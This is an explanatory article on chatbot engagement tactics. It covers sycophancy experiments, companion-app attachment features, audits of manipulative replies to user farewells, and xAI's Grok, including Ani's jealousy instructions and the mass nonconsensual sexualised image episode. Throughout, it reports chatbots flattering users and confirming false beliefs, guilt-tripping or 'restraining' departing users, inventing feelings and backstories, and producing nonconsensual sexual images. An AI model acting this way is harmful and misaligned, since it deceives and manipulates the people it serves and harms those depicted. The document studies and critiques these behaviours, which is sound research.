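*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by using a neutral chatbot that offered several perspectives without taking sides. The neutral and sycophantic chatbots both ran on GPT-4o and had the same instructions on tone. In the longest study, 1,364 American adults were assigned a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations with it over three weeks, on subjects where approval might do some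 harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

Over the three weeks, people with the sycophantic chatbot reported less satisfaction with their real social lives than people with the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale). A randomly chosen person from the neutral group would be more satisfied than one from the sycophantic group about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. The sycophantic group still preferred, on average, to get advice from friends and family rather than the chatbot, but less strongly than the neutral group did. They felt almost as well understood by the chatbot as by the people they knew, and the researchers think this comparison made other people seem less satisfying.

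The sycophantic group spent as much time with other people as the neutral group did and felt just as well understood by them. They were no less humble about their own opinions, and their emotional wellbeing was no worse. The drop in social satisfaction was an exploratory result, not a test of one of the study's main hypotheses. The researchers measured satisfaction during the three weeks, when people without a chatbot filled in no surveys, so the study can't show whether the sycophantic chatbot lowered satisfaction or the neutral one raised it.

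A separate experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, with 1,099 people, complicates Cheng and colleagues' result. After one conversation about a conflict, people who had used a sycophantic chatbot blamed the other person no more than those who had used a neutral one, and were no worse at seeing that person's point of view. Ibrahim and colleagues did not ask about apologising or making amends, so this isn't a failed replication, but it suggests that part of the effect in the live experiment came from the critical chatbot, which may have pushed people towards making peace.

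Ibrahim and colleagues also let 500 people try all three styles, unlabelled and in random order, and choose one to continue with. Just under 55% chose the sycophantic chatbot, compared with the third expected by chance. They mostly said it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. A company that kept the most popular version would have kept the flattering one, though about 45% of people preferred another. Letting users choose a personality, as OpenAI does, could serve that minority, but the majority would still have the chatbot they like, along with any harm it does them.

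### How people rate advice they later regret

The experiments measured opinions soon after people had received advice, but Anthropic had data on what some users thought after acting on it. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used an automated system to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the chatbot might be weakening users' judgement. These signs were confirming dubious beliefs, making moral judgements on the user's behalf, and taking over personal decisions, for example by scripting messages to a partner. Severe cases were rare, from about one conversation in 1,300 for false beliefs to one in 6,000 for decisions. Claude most often encouraged false beliefs through flattering agreement. Users usually asked for these replies, with questions such as "am I wrong?", and seldom objected to them.

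The researchers then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The share fell below average in conversations with signs that the user had acted on Claude's moral judgements or scripts. Some of these users had sent a message that Claude wrote and immediately regretted it. But users who seemed to have adopted a false belief kept giving high ratings, presumably because they still believed it.

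The reversal is partly a result of the method, because the system often used expressions of regret to identify people who had acted on the advice. People who rate conversations may also be atypical, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more careful reply. Even so, the pattern points to a weakness in the signal that OpenAI added in April 2025. Most people press the thumbs-up before they have tried the advice, and the people it misleads most may never change their minds.

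Training can reduce the problem without removing it. Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They used it to choose among up to 32 replies to each of 360 prompts designed to invite bad advice. The chosen replies undermined users' judgement about as often as replies picked at random, so the reward model did not filter out such replies, though raw thumbs-up data might have favoured them.

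### How newer models score

Newer models do better on companies' sycophancy tests. *Sycophancy Evaluation on Offline Evaluation Set*, a page on the benchmark tracker Wizwand, lists scores of 14.5 for GPT-4o, 5.2 for the standard GPT-5 and 4.0 for the version that reasons before answering, where lower is better. The standard GPT-5, which users called cold, scored about two-thirds lower than GPT-4o, which they campaigned to keep. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5 several times while adding warmth back, so its scores are not a reliable guide to how ChatGPT behaves now.

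Anthropic reports that sycophancy has declined across generations of Claude but has not disappeared. In June 2026 it found that Claude Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6, but slightly more prone to what Anthropic calls "wet blanket" replies, which are needlessly discouraging, dismissive or moralising. A company needs to measure both faults, because a chatbot that criticised everyone would do very well on a test for sycophancy alone. The two companies' results cannot be compared because each uses its own test.

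## Companion features and messages that delay leaving

Almost any chatbot can flatter, so flattery gives a user little reason to stay with one rather than another. The makers of companion apps also try to build a relationship between the user and the chatbot, which can bring people back even when the last conversation was dull. Researchers have described the features involved in some detail but tested few of them separately. The best experiments study the moment when the user says goodbye.

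### Features that build attachment

The most basic feature is a character that stays the same from day to day. Brigham, Qin and Kohno (2026), in *Examining Risks in the AI Companion Application Ecosystem*, divided 29 companion apps into two groups. On 16 of them, including Character.AI, Talkie and PolyBuzz, people can publish their own characters and try other people's. The other 13, including Replika, steer each user towards one character or a few. The two designs probably keep people in different ways. Someone who tires of a character on Talkie can try another without leaving the app, while leaving Replika means giving up a character that exists nowhere else.

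Memory makes switching harder too, because a rival's chatbot would start with no knowledge of the user. Being remembered can also feel like affection. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), Chen and Hiniker interviewed 16 people who had been in romantic relationships with chatbots as young adults. One said that when her companion mentioned a small detail from days earlier, she felt it really cared about her. Companies can also charge for memory. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026), by Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, found that Paradot tells users it is creating memories and shows them an offer to upgrade when they tap to read them. But memory made little difference in Kirk and colleagues' four-week experiment.

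Many characters also claim to have feelings and needs. One of Chen and Hiniker's interviewees said good morning to her companion and told it she loved it, and it kept asking whether she meant it. In *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025) propose, as a hypothesis to test, that characters who seem anxious about being abandoned, or who make people feel protective, can make leaving feel like neglect. They also quote a Replika user who had avoided the app for about a day, worrying how the character would manage if the user were ever unable to come back.

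A paper summarised by Iyer (2025), in *New Research Sheds Light on AI ‘Companions’*, argues that companion makers give characters invented life stories to get users to confide in return, since exchanging personal information brings people closer. An autistic man told Chen and Hiniker that his companion said it was autistic too and that its family had hated it. The story was false, but he said that relating to the character helped his mental health and that the app was worth the $40 he paid.

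Follow-up questions are a simpler way to lengthen a session. "Every time I said something, she had something else to ask me," one Replika user recalled. When a man who had confided in Grok told it that its words had made him feel better, it asked him to describe the feeling, though the conversation might have ended naturally there. Chai's early reward model would have favoured such questions because it credited replies that users answered. Meta's training on heart reactions, however, roughly halved follow-up questions.

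Other features come from mobile games. Replika, Linky and Paradot give users virtual currency the first time they open the app each day, according to Rauh and colleagues. These rewards resemble a streak, which counts consecutive days of use, but a user who misses a day loses only that day's reward. Daily rewards could raise the number of daily active users without making anyone's conversations longer or better. The same three apps assign a level to the user's "relationship" with a character, and higher levels unlock features such as greater "intimacy".

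Brigham and colleagues found levels of some kind on 12 of the 30 apps they explored, including seven of the ten with the most reviews. Three apps rewarded users for time spent. Anna AI Sweetheart, for example, gave one "gem" for every five minutes. On 19 apps, users could pay for better chat, such as unlimited messages.

A limit on free messages can make a user's quarrels with a companion profitable for the company. One woman told Chen and Hiniker that when she argued with her companion, it would angrily block her. She used up her free messages trying to win it back, and then had to pay for more. It's unclear whether anyone at the company planned this, but under a daily limit, anything that makes a user send more messages will also sell more of them, even if nobody intends it.

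### Messages the chatbot sends first

A chatbot that only replies depends on users opening the app, so many companion apps send notifications that read like messages from the character. Linky sent Rauh and colleagues dozens of notifications a day, and turning them off involved at least four settings on two screens. Linky and Paradot also give users virtual currency for enabling notifications.

These messages can reach people when they have chosen to be with someone else. When a Character.AI user in Chen and Hiniker's study visited her boyfriend in another city, her AI companion sent notifications asking where she was and why she was with "a person and not me right now".

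In 2025, Meta began preparing chatbots that people make with its AI Studio to message users first. Business Insider revealed the project, called Omni, after obtaining guidelines from Alignerr, a firm that was helping to train the chatbots. TechCentral.ie (2025) reported that one sample character, the "Maestro of Movie Magic", might ask whether the user had found any new favourite soundtracks. According to the guidelines, quoted in Engadget's *Meta is reportedly training its AI chatbots to send unprompted messages*, the project would provide value for users and help to "improve re-engagement and user retention".

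That statement is good evidence for the critics' second premise, because it gives retention as a purpose of a particular behaviour. But The Decoder reported that a character could write first only to someone who had sent it at least five messages within 14 days, and could send only one follow-up. According to heise online's *Meta apparently plans proactive AI chatbots that address users without request*, Meta confirmed the test to TechCrunch and promised that the chatbot would stop if the user didn't reply. A user who wanted to be left alone could therefore ignore a single message, which is much easier than finding four settings on Linky.

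Even one message per person can noticeably raise daily use. Suppose 10,000 people who would otherwise have stayed away that day receive a follow-up, and one in ten answers it. The company gains 1,000 daily active users that day. Some of them will be glad of the reminder and others will reply out of politeness, but they all count equally as active users.

### Telling persuasion from manipulation

Nearly every business tries to bring its customers back, so we need a test that doesn't condemn every reminder. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, give three criteria for emotional manipulation when a user is leaving:

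1. The message appeals to a specific emotion, such as guilt or fear of missing out.
2. It comes after the user has clearly signalled an intention to leave.
3. It tries to override that intention by exploiting emotional vulnerability.

The third criterion is the most important and the hardest to apply. One test is whether the message gives the user a reason to stay that would still seem good after some thought. Manipulation differs from persuasion in trying to keep the user without such a reason. For example, "Before you go, your train tomorrow has been cancelled" may alarm a user who has just said goodbye, but it is useful if true.

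People respond socially to chatbots even when they know they are talking to software, as Michal Luria of the Center for Democracy and Technology explains in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (Karpas, 2026). A message can therefore manipulate someone who fully understands what a chatbot is, so asking whether it would still work on someone who knew what was going on is not a reliable test of manipulation.

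The criteria give different results for three typical lines.

| Line | Emotion it appeals to | Follows a goodbye? | Good reason to stay? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "What are you doing this weekend?", at the end of an ordinary reply | Little or none | No | Not needed | Not manipulation |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | Curiosity | Yes | Only if the thing is worth hearing | Usually manipulation |
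| "Please don't leave, I need you" | Guilt | Yes | No | Manipulation |

Ending a reply with a question is not manipulative in itself, but a chatbot that does so every time may still take up time that the user would rather have kept. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, this would make the chatbot more "moreish", and the user could end up worse off even though no one had manipulated her. The question would be harder to defend if the chatbot asked it after she had said good night twice.

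People often say "one more thing" honestly, but a chatbot with something useful to tell the user could simply say it. Withholding it creates the pull to stay. In their experiments, De Freitas and colleagues copied the line from a real app's reply and had their own chatbot send it to everyone in one group. The chatbot had nothing more to tell them when it sent the line. If a participant asked what the "one more thing" was, the model made something up.

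The third line fails because the need it describes is invented. A language model does not run between messages, so the character is not waiting for the user to return. The main exception is role-play. Linky has a category for obsessive and possessive lovers, and someone who picks one may enjoy being begged to stay as part of the story. The user's goodbye may also be part of the story, so neither a chatbot nor a researcher can always tell whether the user means to leave.

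Manipulation in this sense is narrower than a dark pattern, a design that steers users into acting against their own intentions or interests. Rauh and colleagues include designs that benefit the company at the expense of users' welfare "regardless of designer intent". Luria gave Karpas a still broader definition, covering any interaction that nudges a user in a direction that puts the company's interest first. A large "subscribe" button beside a tiny "X" could be a dark pattern by either definition, but it involves no emotional appeal. Counts of dark patterns and counts of manipulative messages therefore measure different things.

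### What companion apps reply to a goodbye

De Freitas and colleagues first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots or just close the app. They searched three sets of conversations for about 60 expressions such as "gtg" and "ttyl". Farewells appeared in 23% of conversations with Cleverbot, an older chatbot, and in about 12% of those in the other two sets. The share was higher in longer conversations and passed half in some of the longest.

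The researchers then tested six companion apps. On each app, GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges, and then the researchers sent a goodbye from a prepared list, such as "I think I'll log off now". They did this 200 times per app, and two of the researchers sorted the replies. They classified 374 of the 1,000 replies from five of the apps as manipulative.

| App | Manipulative replies out of 200 | Share |
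|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 118 | 59% |
| Talkie | 114 | 57% |
| Replika | 62 | 31% |
| Character.AI | 53 | 26.5% |
| Chai | 27 | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0 | 0% |

Flourish is a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, a company legally committed to a social purpose. The researchers included it because they expected it to behave differently.

The manipulative replies used six tactics. The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used more than one.

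| Tactic | What the chatbot does | Share of the 374 |
|---|---|---|
| Premature exit | Suggests that the user is leaving too soon | 34% |
| Emotional neglect | Implies that leaving will hurt it | 21% |
| Pressure to respond | Demands an answer to a question | 20% |
| Fear of missing out | Hints at something the user will miss | 16% |
| Restraint | Acts as if the user can't leave without permission, for example by "grabbing" an arm | 13% |
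| Ignoring the goodbye | Carries on as if the user hadn't said it | 3% |

The largest category is also the most debatable. The researchers counted "You're leaving already?" as manipulation, though a polite host might say the same thing. Without the 128 replies that used this tactic, the overall rate would fall from 37% of goodbyes to about 25%, or slightly more because some of those replies also used another tactic and would still count.

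No real user was saying goodbye, although the paper's abstract calls these "real farewells". The figures describe how the apps respond to a goodbye after four exchanges, and the rate could be higher or lower for someone who has talked to the same character for a year. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers chose at random from the popular characters on the screen, so the results for those apps depend on which characters were popular that day as well as on the company's model.

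### Whether the tactics work

De Freitas and colleagues tested whether such replies keep people talking by having 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with a GPT-4 companion called Jessie. Participants then sent one of three prepared goodbyes and received either a neutral farewell or a line that used one of five tactics. They could leave at once by clicking a prominent button or continue for up to ten minutes. They did not know they would be paid for the extra time.

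In a separate experiment, 1,137 adults read a short exchange on a fictional app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it. The table combines the two experiments.

| Reply to the goodbye | Later messages | Seconds spent | Intent to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Fear of missing out ("one more thing") | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Restraint | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Pressure to respond | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
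| Premature exit | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Emotional neglect ("I need you") | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

All five tactics kept people longer than the neutral farewell did. Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) reports the largest effect as a 14-fold increase in engagement. The averages in the table imply nearly 16 times as many messages. The figures differ because the researchers counted only the increase over the neutral group. Both ratios make the effect sound larger than it was, since people in the neutral group sent almost no further messages. In absolute terms, the "one more thing" line added about three and a half messages and 82 seconds.

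Something other than manipulation may explain some of the difference. The neutral reply wished people "a calm and peaceful day", which closes the conversation, while the other five invited an answer. The researchers did not test an ordinary friendly question, such as "Any plans for tonight?", so they cannot separate the effect of the emotional appeal from the effect of giving people something to reply to.

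They also read 250 conversations in which people kept writing after a manipulative message. Three-quarters of these people repeated that they were leaving, and 43% answered politely. One person, told that the chatbot had grabbed their arm, offered to talk again "after 8:00 pm EST". Others objected, including one who replied "weirdo...".

Participants then rated how they had felt when they read the chatbot's reply. Anger helped to explain why people sent more messages and wrote more words under all five tactics. It did not help to explain why they stayed longer, apparently because angry participants told the chatbot off and then left. Curiosity helped to explain all three effects of "one more thing". Guilt and enjoyment explained none of them, though the enjoyment questions measured whether participants expected continuing to be fun, not whether it was.

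A repeat with 1,160 people gave similar results. "One more thing" raised curiosity by 15 to 18 points on a 100-point scale but did not change expected enjoyment. It worked as well after five minutes of chat as after 15. This fits Kirk and colleagues' finding that people can want more of a chatbot without liking it more. But curiosity accounted for only six or seven seconds of the extra time. If the total effect was about as large as in the first experiment, most of it remains unexplained. Many people may have asked "what is it?" because that is the usual response.

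The tactics differ most in how much they harm the company. Restraint, neglect and pressure all made people more inclined to quit, but "one more thing" did not. Karpas quotes De Freitas as saying that people are "not very good at detecting" such manipulation. In De Freitas's own data, though, readers did rate the "one more thing" line as more manipulative than the neutral one, but they didn't hold it against the app.

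Participants in these experiments had no app to quit, so their ratings are a weak guide to whether real users would leave. Still, the results suggest what would happen if a company chose between such lines by A/B test. "One more thing" would produce the most messages and time in the app, probably with no rise in cancellations. "I need you" added the fewest messages and had among the worst ratings, so even a company that cared only about usage would have good reason to remove it. Market pressure may therefore remove the most offensive lines while keeping those that are most effective at delaying users from leaving.

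Manipulative replies to farewells probably add very little to total use. If 12% to 23% of conversations include a farewell, 37% of farewells get such a reply, and each reply adds 44 seconds (the average for the five tactics), they add two to four seconds per conversation. That can't explain why people spend more than an hour a day on Character.AI. The estimate comes from people talking to Jessie for the first time, and someone attached to a character for months may find it much harder to leave. But the main objection to these replies is that they disregard a decision the user has just made, which is true however few seconds they add.

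### Audits of whole apps

Three studies published in 2026 examined more than what happens when a user says goodbye. Their numbers can't be combined with each other or with those of De Freitas and colleagues because the methods differ too much.

| Study | Products | Method | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues | 6 apps | 200 scripted goodbyes on each | Manipulative replies |
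| Brigham and colleagues | 30 of 489 apps | One researcher explored each app and sent nine scripted messages, without paying | Apps with a given feature |
| Rauh and colleagues | 5 apps | Scripted tours of each app before and after paying, with at least two people marking what they saw | Each appearance of a dark pattern |
| Chen and Hiniker | 14 chatbots | Interviews with 16 users and chat excerpts from 13 | Nothing (it describes experiences) |

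Brigham and colleagues covered the most apps. They searched both app stores for "AI companion", "AI girlfriend" and "AI boyfriend" and found 489 apps that met their definition. They then explored the ten with the most reviews, ten chosen at random from the rest of the top tenth, and ten from the remainder. This gives a fair idea of which features exist and whether only the biggest apps have them. On two apps, neither in the top ten, users who tried to leave a chat saw a screen where the companion pleaded with them and suggested that leaving would be "cruel". On Replika, a user who tried to delete an account saw the character with its arms crossed, beside the words "Is this the end?"

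Rauh and colleagues, at Trinity College Dublin, looked more closely at fewer apps: Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi. They recorded 276 dark patterns, of which 87 involved unclear, missing or misleading information, 100 involved the way the app presented choices, and 89 fitted neither group. The total counts appearances on the screen, so an app with more screens can score higher without being any worse. Many of the patterns also have little to do with users' attachment to a character. More than half of those in how apps presented choices made one option more prominent than another, often with a large button for subscribing and a small one for declining, which may cost users money.

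The Dublin team also told each character they planned to unsubscribe and delete the app. Nomi's character replied "Wait, please don't go!" and said it valued their friendship. Replika's asked why they wanted to cancel, a question many companies ask departing customers. HiWaifu's tried to make them feel slightly guilty but then described itself walking away, and Paradot's sent a portrait with a blank expression. These replies show that such messages occur, but one reply per app is too few to estimate how often.

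Both sets of researchers behaved like new users, so they could have missed anything that develops over months. Chen and Hiniker interviewed sixteen people who had been with their companions for one month to two years. They described behaviour that a short test would probably miss, including jealousy, repeated accusations of infidelity and, in one case, a character that threatened suicide when a woman tried to end the relationship. But Chen and Hiniker recruited on Reddit, RedNote and Discord and also approached people who had posted about their relationships, and participants chose which excerpts to share. Interviews with a sample like this can show that the behaviour occurs but can't be used to estimate how common it is.

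### Who designed the tactics

All four studies raise the question of intent, although none had access to a company's internal records. *AI Companions* (2026), an AI Accountability Lab policy briefing by members of the Dublin team, describes the presence of known dark patterns as "a sufficient indicator of the designer's intent". That is reasonable for daily rewards, relationship levels, subscription buttons and fixed exit screens that call the user cruel, because someone had to decide to build them. The exit screens are better evidence of design than anything in the farewell audit, although Brigham and colleagues found them on only two apps.

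When a chatbot pleads with a user to stay, the company may never have seen the reply, because a language model generated it. The model has learned from novels and scripts in which lovers beg each other to stay. A user may have written the character to be possessive, training on engagement may have rewarded clinging, or the company may have asked for it in the character's instructions, as xAI did with Ani. De Freitas and colleagues write that some companies "actively exploit" farewells, but their audit does not support that claim, and they list the origin of the tactics as a question for future research.

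Two of Chen and Hiniker's cases suggest that a chatbot can act this way without a companion company planning it. In one, another user had created the character that threatened suicide, basing it on a mentally ill character from a book. In the other, a student said he was tired of studying, and ChatGPT, a general assistant, responded by wondering whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved. He was in a romantic relationship with ChatGPT, which may have been playing the part he had given it.

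Chai's result also fits poorly with the view that engagement training explains the tactics. Chai had the lowest rate of manipulative replies of the five, though we might have expected the highest, because its early reward model would have favored a reply that drew one more message after a goodbye. Chai may have changed its training since 2023, or goodbyes may have been too rare in its data to have much effect.

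Flourish's result shows that a companion app can let users leave without trying to delay them, which suggests that the other apps could avoid this behaviour too. It doesn't show that commercial pressure causes the behaviour, because Flourish also differs from the other apps in its purpose, its characters and probably its instructions. Companies can check their own logs for these replies far more easily than outsiders can. A new audit of the same five apps would test intent better than the original did, because any company that was unaware of the replies then has had since 2025 to remove them.

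## Sexual and romantic features as a way to grow

Researchers can rarely tell whether a company meant its chatbot to cling to users. Ani, the flirtatious character that xAI added to Grok in July 2025, is an exception, because the Washington Post found xAI's instructions to the model in the source code of Grok's website. The instructions called for jealousy and possessiveness as well as sexual talk. Giving adults sexual content they ask for is different from using sex or romance to keep them in the app, though arguments about sexual chatbots often treat the two as the same.

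### Content that adults ask for and behaviour that keeps them

If an adult asks a chatbot for an erotic story, reads it and closes the app, the company has no more hold on her than a bookshop has on someone who buys a novel. A character that sulks when she mentions a friend may never say anything sexual, but it can make her feel guilty about leaving. We can tell the two cases apart by asking who starts the behaviour and whether it makes stopping harder.

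The table applies both questions to Grok's companions. The instructions come from the Post investigation by Siddiqui and colleagues. The other features come from *Grok and @grok on X*, an assessment by Common Sense Media, which rates technology for families.

| Behaviour | Who starts it | Does it make stopping harder? |
|---|---|---|
| Ani talks explicitly | The user, by choosing Ani, or Ani, which steers chats that way | Not by itself |
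| Ani is "EXTREMELY JEALOUS" and "possessive of the user" | xAI | Yes, for anyone who comes to care about Ani |
| Another companion fills a lull with "a fun question or a random story" | xAI | A little |
| Keeping up a streak unlocks clothing for a companion | xAI | Yes, because a break in use costs the user progress |
| A notification invites the user back to a sexual scene | xAI | Yes, because it arrives after the user has stopped |

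The clothing reward shows that the same content can be sold as a product or used to keep users coming back. If xAI simply sold the outfits, an adult could buy one and leave. Instead, xAI makes them depend on a streak, which gives users a reason to return. The instruction about lulls contains nothing sexual, but its purpose is plainly to prolong the conversation, and a ban on erotica would not affect it.

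Jealousy is the hardest case, because some people who choose Ani may enjoy it as part of the story, as with Linky's possessive characters. But choosing a flirtatious character doesn't mean asking for a jealous one, and xAI wrote the jealousy into text that users don't normally see. The defence would be much stronger if jealousy were an opt-in setting and the character dropped the act when a user said they had to go.

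It's also unclear whether jealousy keeps people using a chatbot. In the farewell experiments by De Freitas and colleagues, possessive and needy lines delayed people only briefly and made readers much more inclined to quit the app. People who seek out Ani may react differently. xAI has published no test comparing Ani with and without the jealousy, so the instructions are evidence only of what the company wanted.

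### xAI's push for more use

Elon Musk left his US government post in May 2025 and became a constant presence at xAI's offices, where he pressed staff to make Grok more popular. Siddiqui and colleagues based their account of the following months on documents and on interviews with people including more than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI. Some parts of the account are better supported than others.

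| What they report | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| xAI asked staff who shaped Grok's replies to accept exposure to sexual and other disturbing material | A copy of the waiver, which two former employees confirmed |
| xAI instructed companions to hold users' attention | Source code that the Post verified |
| Musk championed a measure called "user active seconds" in meeting after meeting | Two unnamed people |
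| xAI had told reviewers to skip sexual material, then relaxed the rule | Three unnamed people for the old rule, two for the change |
| Safety staff at X repeatedly warned managers that the image tools could produce illegal pictures | Two unnamed people |
| xAI's AI safety team had two or three members for most of 2025 | Two unnamed people |

xAI had originally told reviewers to skip sexual material so that Grok would not learn from their labels to produce it. By the summer of 2025, according to one employee, a team working on Grok's voice features was regularly training it on explicit conversations. xAI issued the waiver a few weeks before Musk left the government, so the change of direction had begun before he returned to the office.

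"User active seconds" measured how long people spent conversing with Grok, so an evening with Ani would add far more to it than a quick answer to a programmer. OpenAI has publicly promised not to optimise for this kind of measure. No source reports that xAI chose Ani's personality because it raised the number. Still, the owner pressed for more conversation time, and there were instructions for prolonging conversations. Together, these are good evidence for the critics' second premise. The instructions would support it even if the unnamed sources were wrong about the measure.

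Other reporting broadly agrees with the Post. Storyboard18's *Elon Musk's xAI under fire as Grok chatbot flagged for NSFW* summarises a Business Insider investigation that interviewed more than 30 current and former workers, 12 of whom described large volumes of explicit material. According to Lee (2026), in *Over half of traffic to Musk's AI Grok is adult content*, some engineers left after xAI assigned them to Ani instead of technical projects. Lee puts the safety team at about six people in late 2025, which could be consistent with the Post's figure if the team grew towards the end of the year. Both figures are far below the dozens of people who did similar work at OpenAI.

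Musk and xAI did not answer the Post's detailed questions. However, Tangermann, in *xAI Workers Leak Disturbing Information About Grok Users*, quotes Musk's warning that such technology would "one-shot the human limbic system", meaning that it would instantly overwhelm people's emotions.

### The image scandal

In December 2025 xAI built its image-editing tools into X. Anyone with an account could ask Grok to alter a photograph, and Grok would post the result publicly. People soon used the tools to undress women in pictures without their consent. Interest rose sharply on 31 December, after Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini, according to *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026). Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the next nine days, about 14 times as many as in the nine days before.

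Two groups estimated how many of the images were sexual. Conger and colleagues, at the New York Times, ran 525,000 of them through two AI models, checked a selection by hand, and conservatively estimated that there were 1.8 million sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaigning nonprofit, took a random sample of 20,000 images from a slightly longer period of 11 days and scaled up the results. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives 4.6 million as the total number of images the Center used for this scaling.

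| | In the sample of 20,000 | Share | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexualised images of anyone | 12,995 | 65% | About 3 million |
| Sexualised images that appear to show children | 101 | 0.5% | About 23,000 |

The second estimate is based on only 101 pictures, so sampling error alone means the true figure could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000. Judging age from a picture adds uncertainty. The Center also counted people in swimwear or underwear as sexualised and did not try to determine who had consented, so three million is not a count of victims. AI Forensics' *Flash Report*, a separate analysis, found that about 2% of images showed people who looked 18 or younger. That share is higher because it includes non-sexual pictures.

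Knobloch notes in *Media report* that X at first described the pictures of minors as "isolated cases", which is hard to reconcile with a rate of about one image in 200. Musk's denial was narrower. He said he was "not aware of any naked underage images" from Grok, which could be true even if the Center's estimate is right, because the estimate included revealing clothing as well as nudity. He added that Grok refuses to make anything illegal and that the company immediately fixes anything unexpected that results from "adversarial hacking" of prompts.

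The claim that misuse took the company by surprise is hard to accept. A post on X about Grok undressing women had drawn more than 27 million views in June 2025. An unnamed person who worked on the image generator told Siddiqui and colleagues that such requests had been common since the spring, and estimated that Grok complied with about 90% of them. If the staff warnings happened as described, managers had also heard about the danger from their own safety teams.

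None of this proves that xAI wanted non-consensual images because they would bring in users. *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images made with AI* (Rankin, 2026) describes a November 2026 lawsuit in which Virginia's attorney general alleged something close to that. The state argued that the companies had removed standard safeguards to push a "lagging product", and that weak safeguards were "not a failure but a feature". Oregon sued on the same day. Both states relied heavily on news investigations, so their complaints don't independently confirm the Post's account.

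xAI's public marketing is better evidence of its motive. From the start, it promoted Grok as a chatbot that would answer "spicy questions" other systems reject, and it later marketed a "spicy mode". In January 2026, 35 attorneys general complained that the company had treated permissive content as a selling point, according to the U.S. Virgin Islands Department of Justice's *Attorney General Gordon C. Rhea Demands Action from xAI*. Advertising sexual freedom for adults doesn't mean xAI wanted users to digitally undress strangers. But because it chose to compete on permissiveness, it clearly needed staff and safeguards to prevent that, and it apparently had few of either.

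X restricted image creation to paying users on 8 January. Virginia said this "simply made that generation profitable". A week later X announced that Grok's account on the platform would no longer make pictures of real people in revealing clothing, but the Times found that the limits did not cover Grok's own app and website. The company, since renamed SpaceX Super Intelligence, told Rankin that it had acted promptly when "bad actors" misused the tool, and that explicit images of real people made without consent have no place in Grok.

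Ani and the image tool served growth in different ways. Ani gives a user a reason to stay in the app, which can raise a measure like active seconds. An image request takes moments, but the picture can reach people on X who have never opened Grok. X's head of product said on 6 January that four days of traffic had brought the highest engagement in the network's history. He didn't mention the images, and other events may have contributed. Grok also rose in the app charts that month, partly because of the publicity.

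### How much of Grok's use is sexual

The highest estimate comes from two recent xAI employees, who told The Information in June 2026 that sexual images and videos, adult role-play and similar activity made up "well over half" of Grok's overall traffic (quoted by the technology blogger Gruber, 2026). Lee reports that even Grok's coding model received a significant share of sexual requests because it was cheaper to use.

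The employees are anonymous, and nobody has published the data behind their estimate or explained what they meant by traffic. If they meant requests, a minority of users could account for most of it. For example, if 90 of 100 people each asked five ordinary questions a day and the other ten each made 60 sexual pictures a day, sexual requests would be 57% of the total. The estimate could therefore be right even if most people use Grok for news or homework.

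Outsiders can probably see only a small part of the images that xAI's models generate. Before it sold shares to the public in 2026, SpaceX disclosed that the models had generated 10 billion images a month in the first quarter, but not what share of them was sexual. At that rate, the 4.4 million images that Grok posted on X in nine days were only about 0.15% of the models' output. The scandal concerned these public images, which researchers could count.

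Novak (2026) obtained complaints about Grok from the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer-protection agency. The article's headline, *'I Want Everything Completely Uncensored'*, quotes one of them. People who complain to a regulator are not a random sample of customers, but the demand suggests that a company that attracts customers by promising few limits will anger some of them when it adds limits.

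### Whether the growth lasted

Grok gained users in the first months of 2026 and then lost many of them. The figures appear to conflict because they cover different dates and the firms counted different things.

| Source of the figure | What it counts | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apptopia | Daily users worldwide | Last quarter of 2025 to first quarter of 2026 | Up 56% |
| SpaceX | Monthly users of Grok features | End of 2025 to end of March 2026 | 89 million to 117 million |
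| AppMagic | Monthly app downloads | January to April 2026 | Over 20 million to 8.3 million |
| Similarweb | Daily users of the mobile app | March to April 2026 | 13.9 million to 12.2 million |

Apptopia's *SpaceX IPO deep dive on Grok and X* compares whole quarters, so a busy January would raise its figure even if use was already falling by March. Apptopia also warned that Grok's churn was high. EconoTimes' *SpaceX Filing Put Grok AI Features at 117 Million Users in March* (2026) reports SpaceX's total, which presumably includes people who use Grok inside X. The download figures come from International Business Times' *'OpenAI Is Coke, Grok Is RC Cola'*.

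Grok fell from the second most-used chatbot app by daily users in January to fifth by April, behind ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, according to Similarweb figures in Aaj TV's *Elon Musk's Grok loses users in 2026 as rivals surge ahead* (2026). In a Recon Analytics survey of American AI users, 0.174% of respondents, or about one in 575, were paying for Grok in the second quarter. By December, International Business Times' *ChatGPT vs Gemini vs Grok vs Claude* (2026) described Grok's growth as having "largely stalled".

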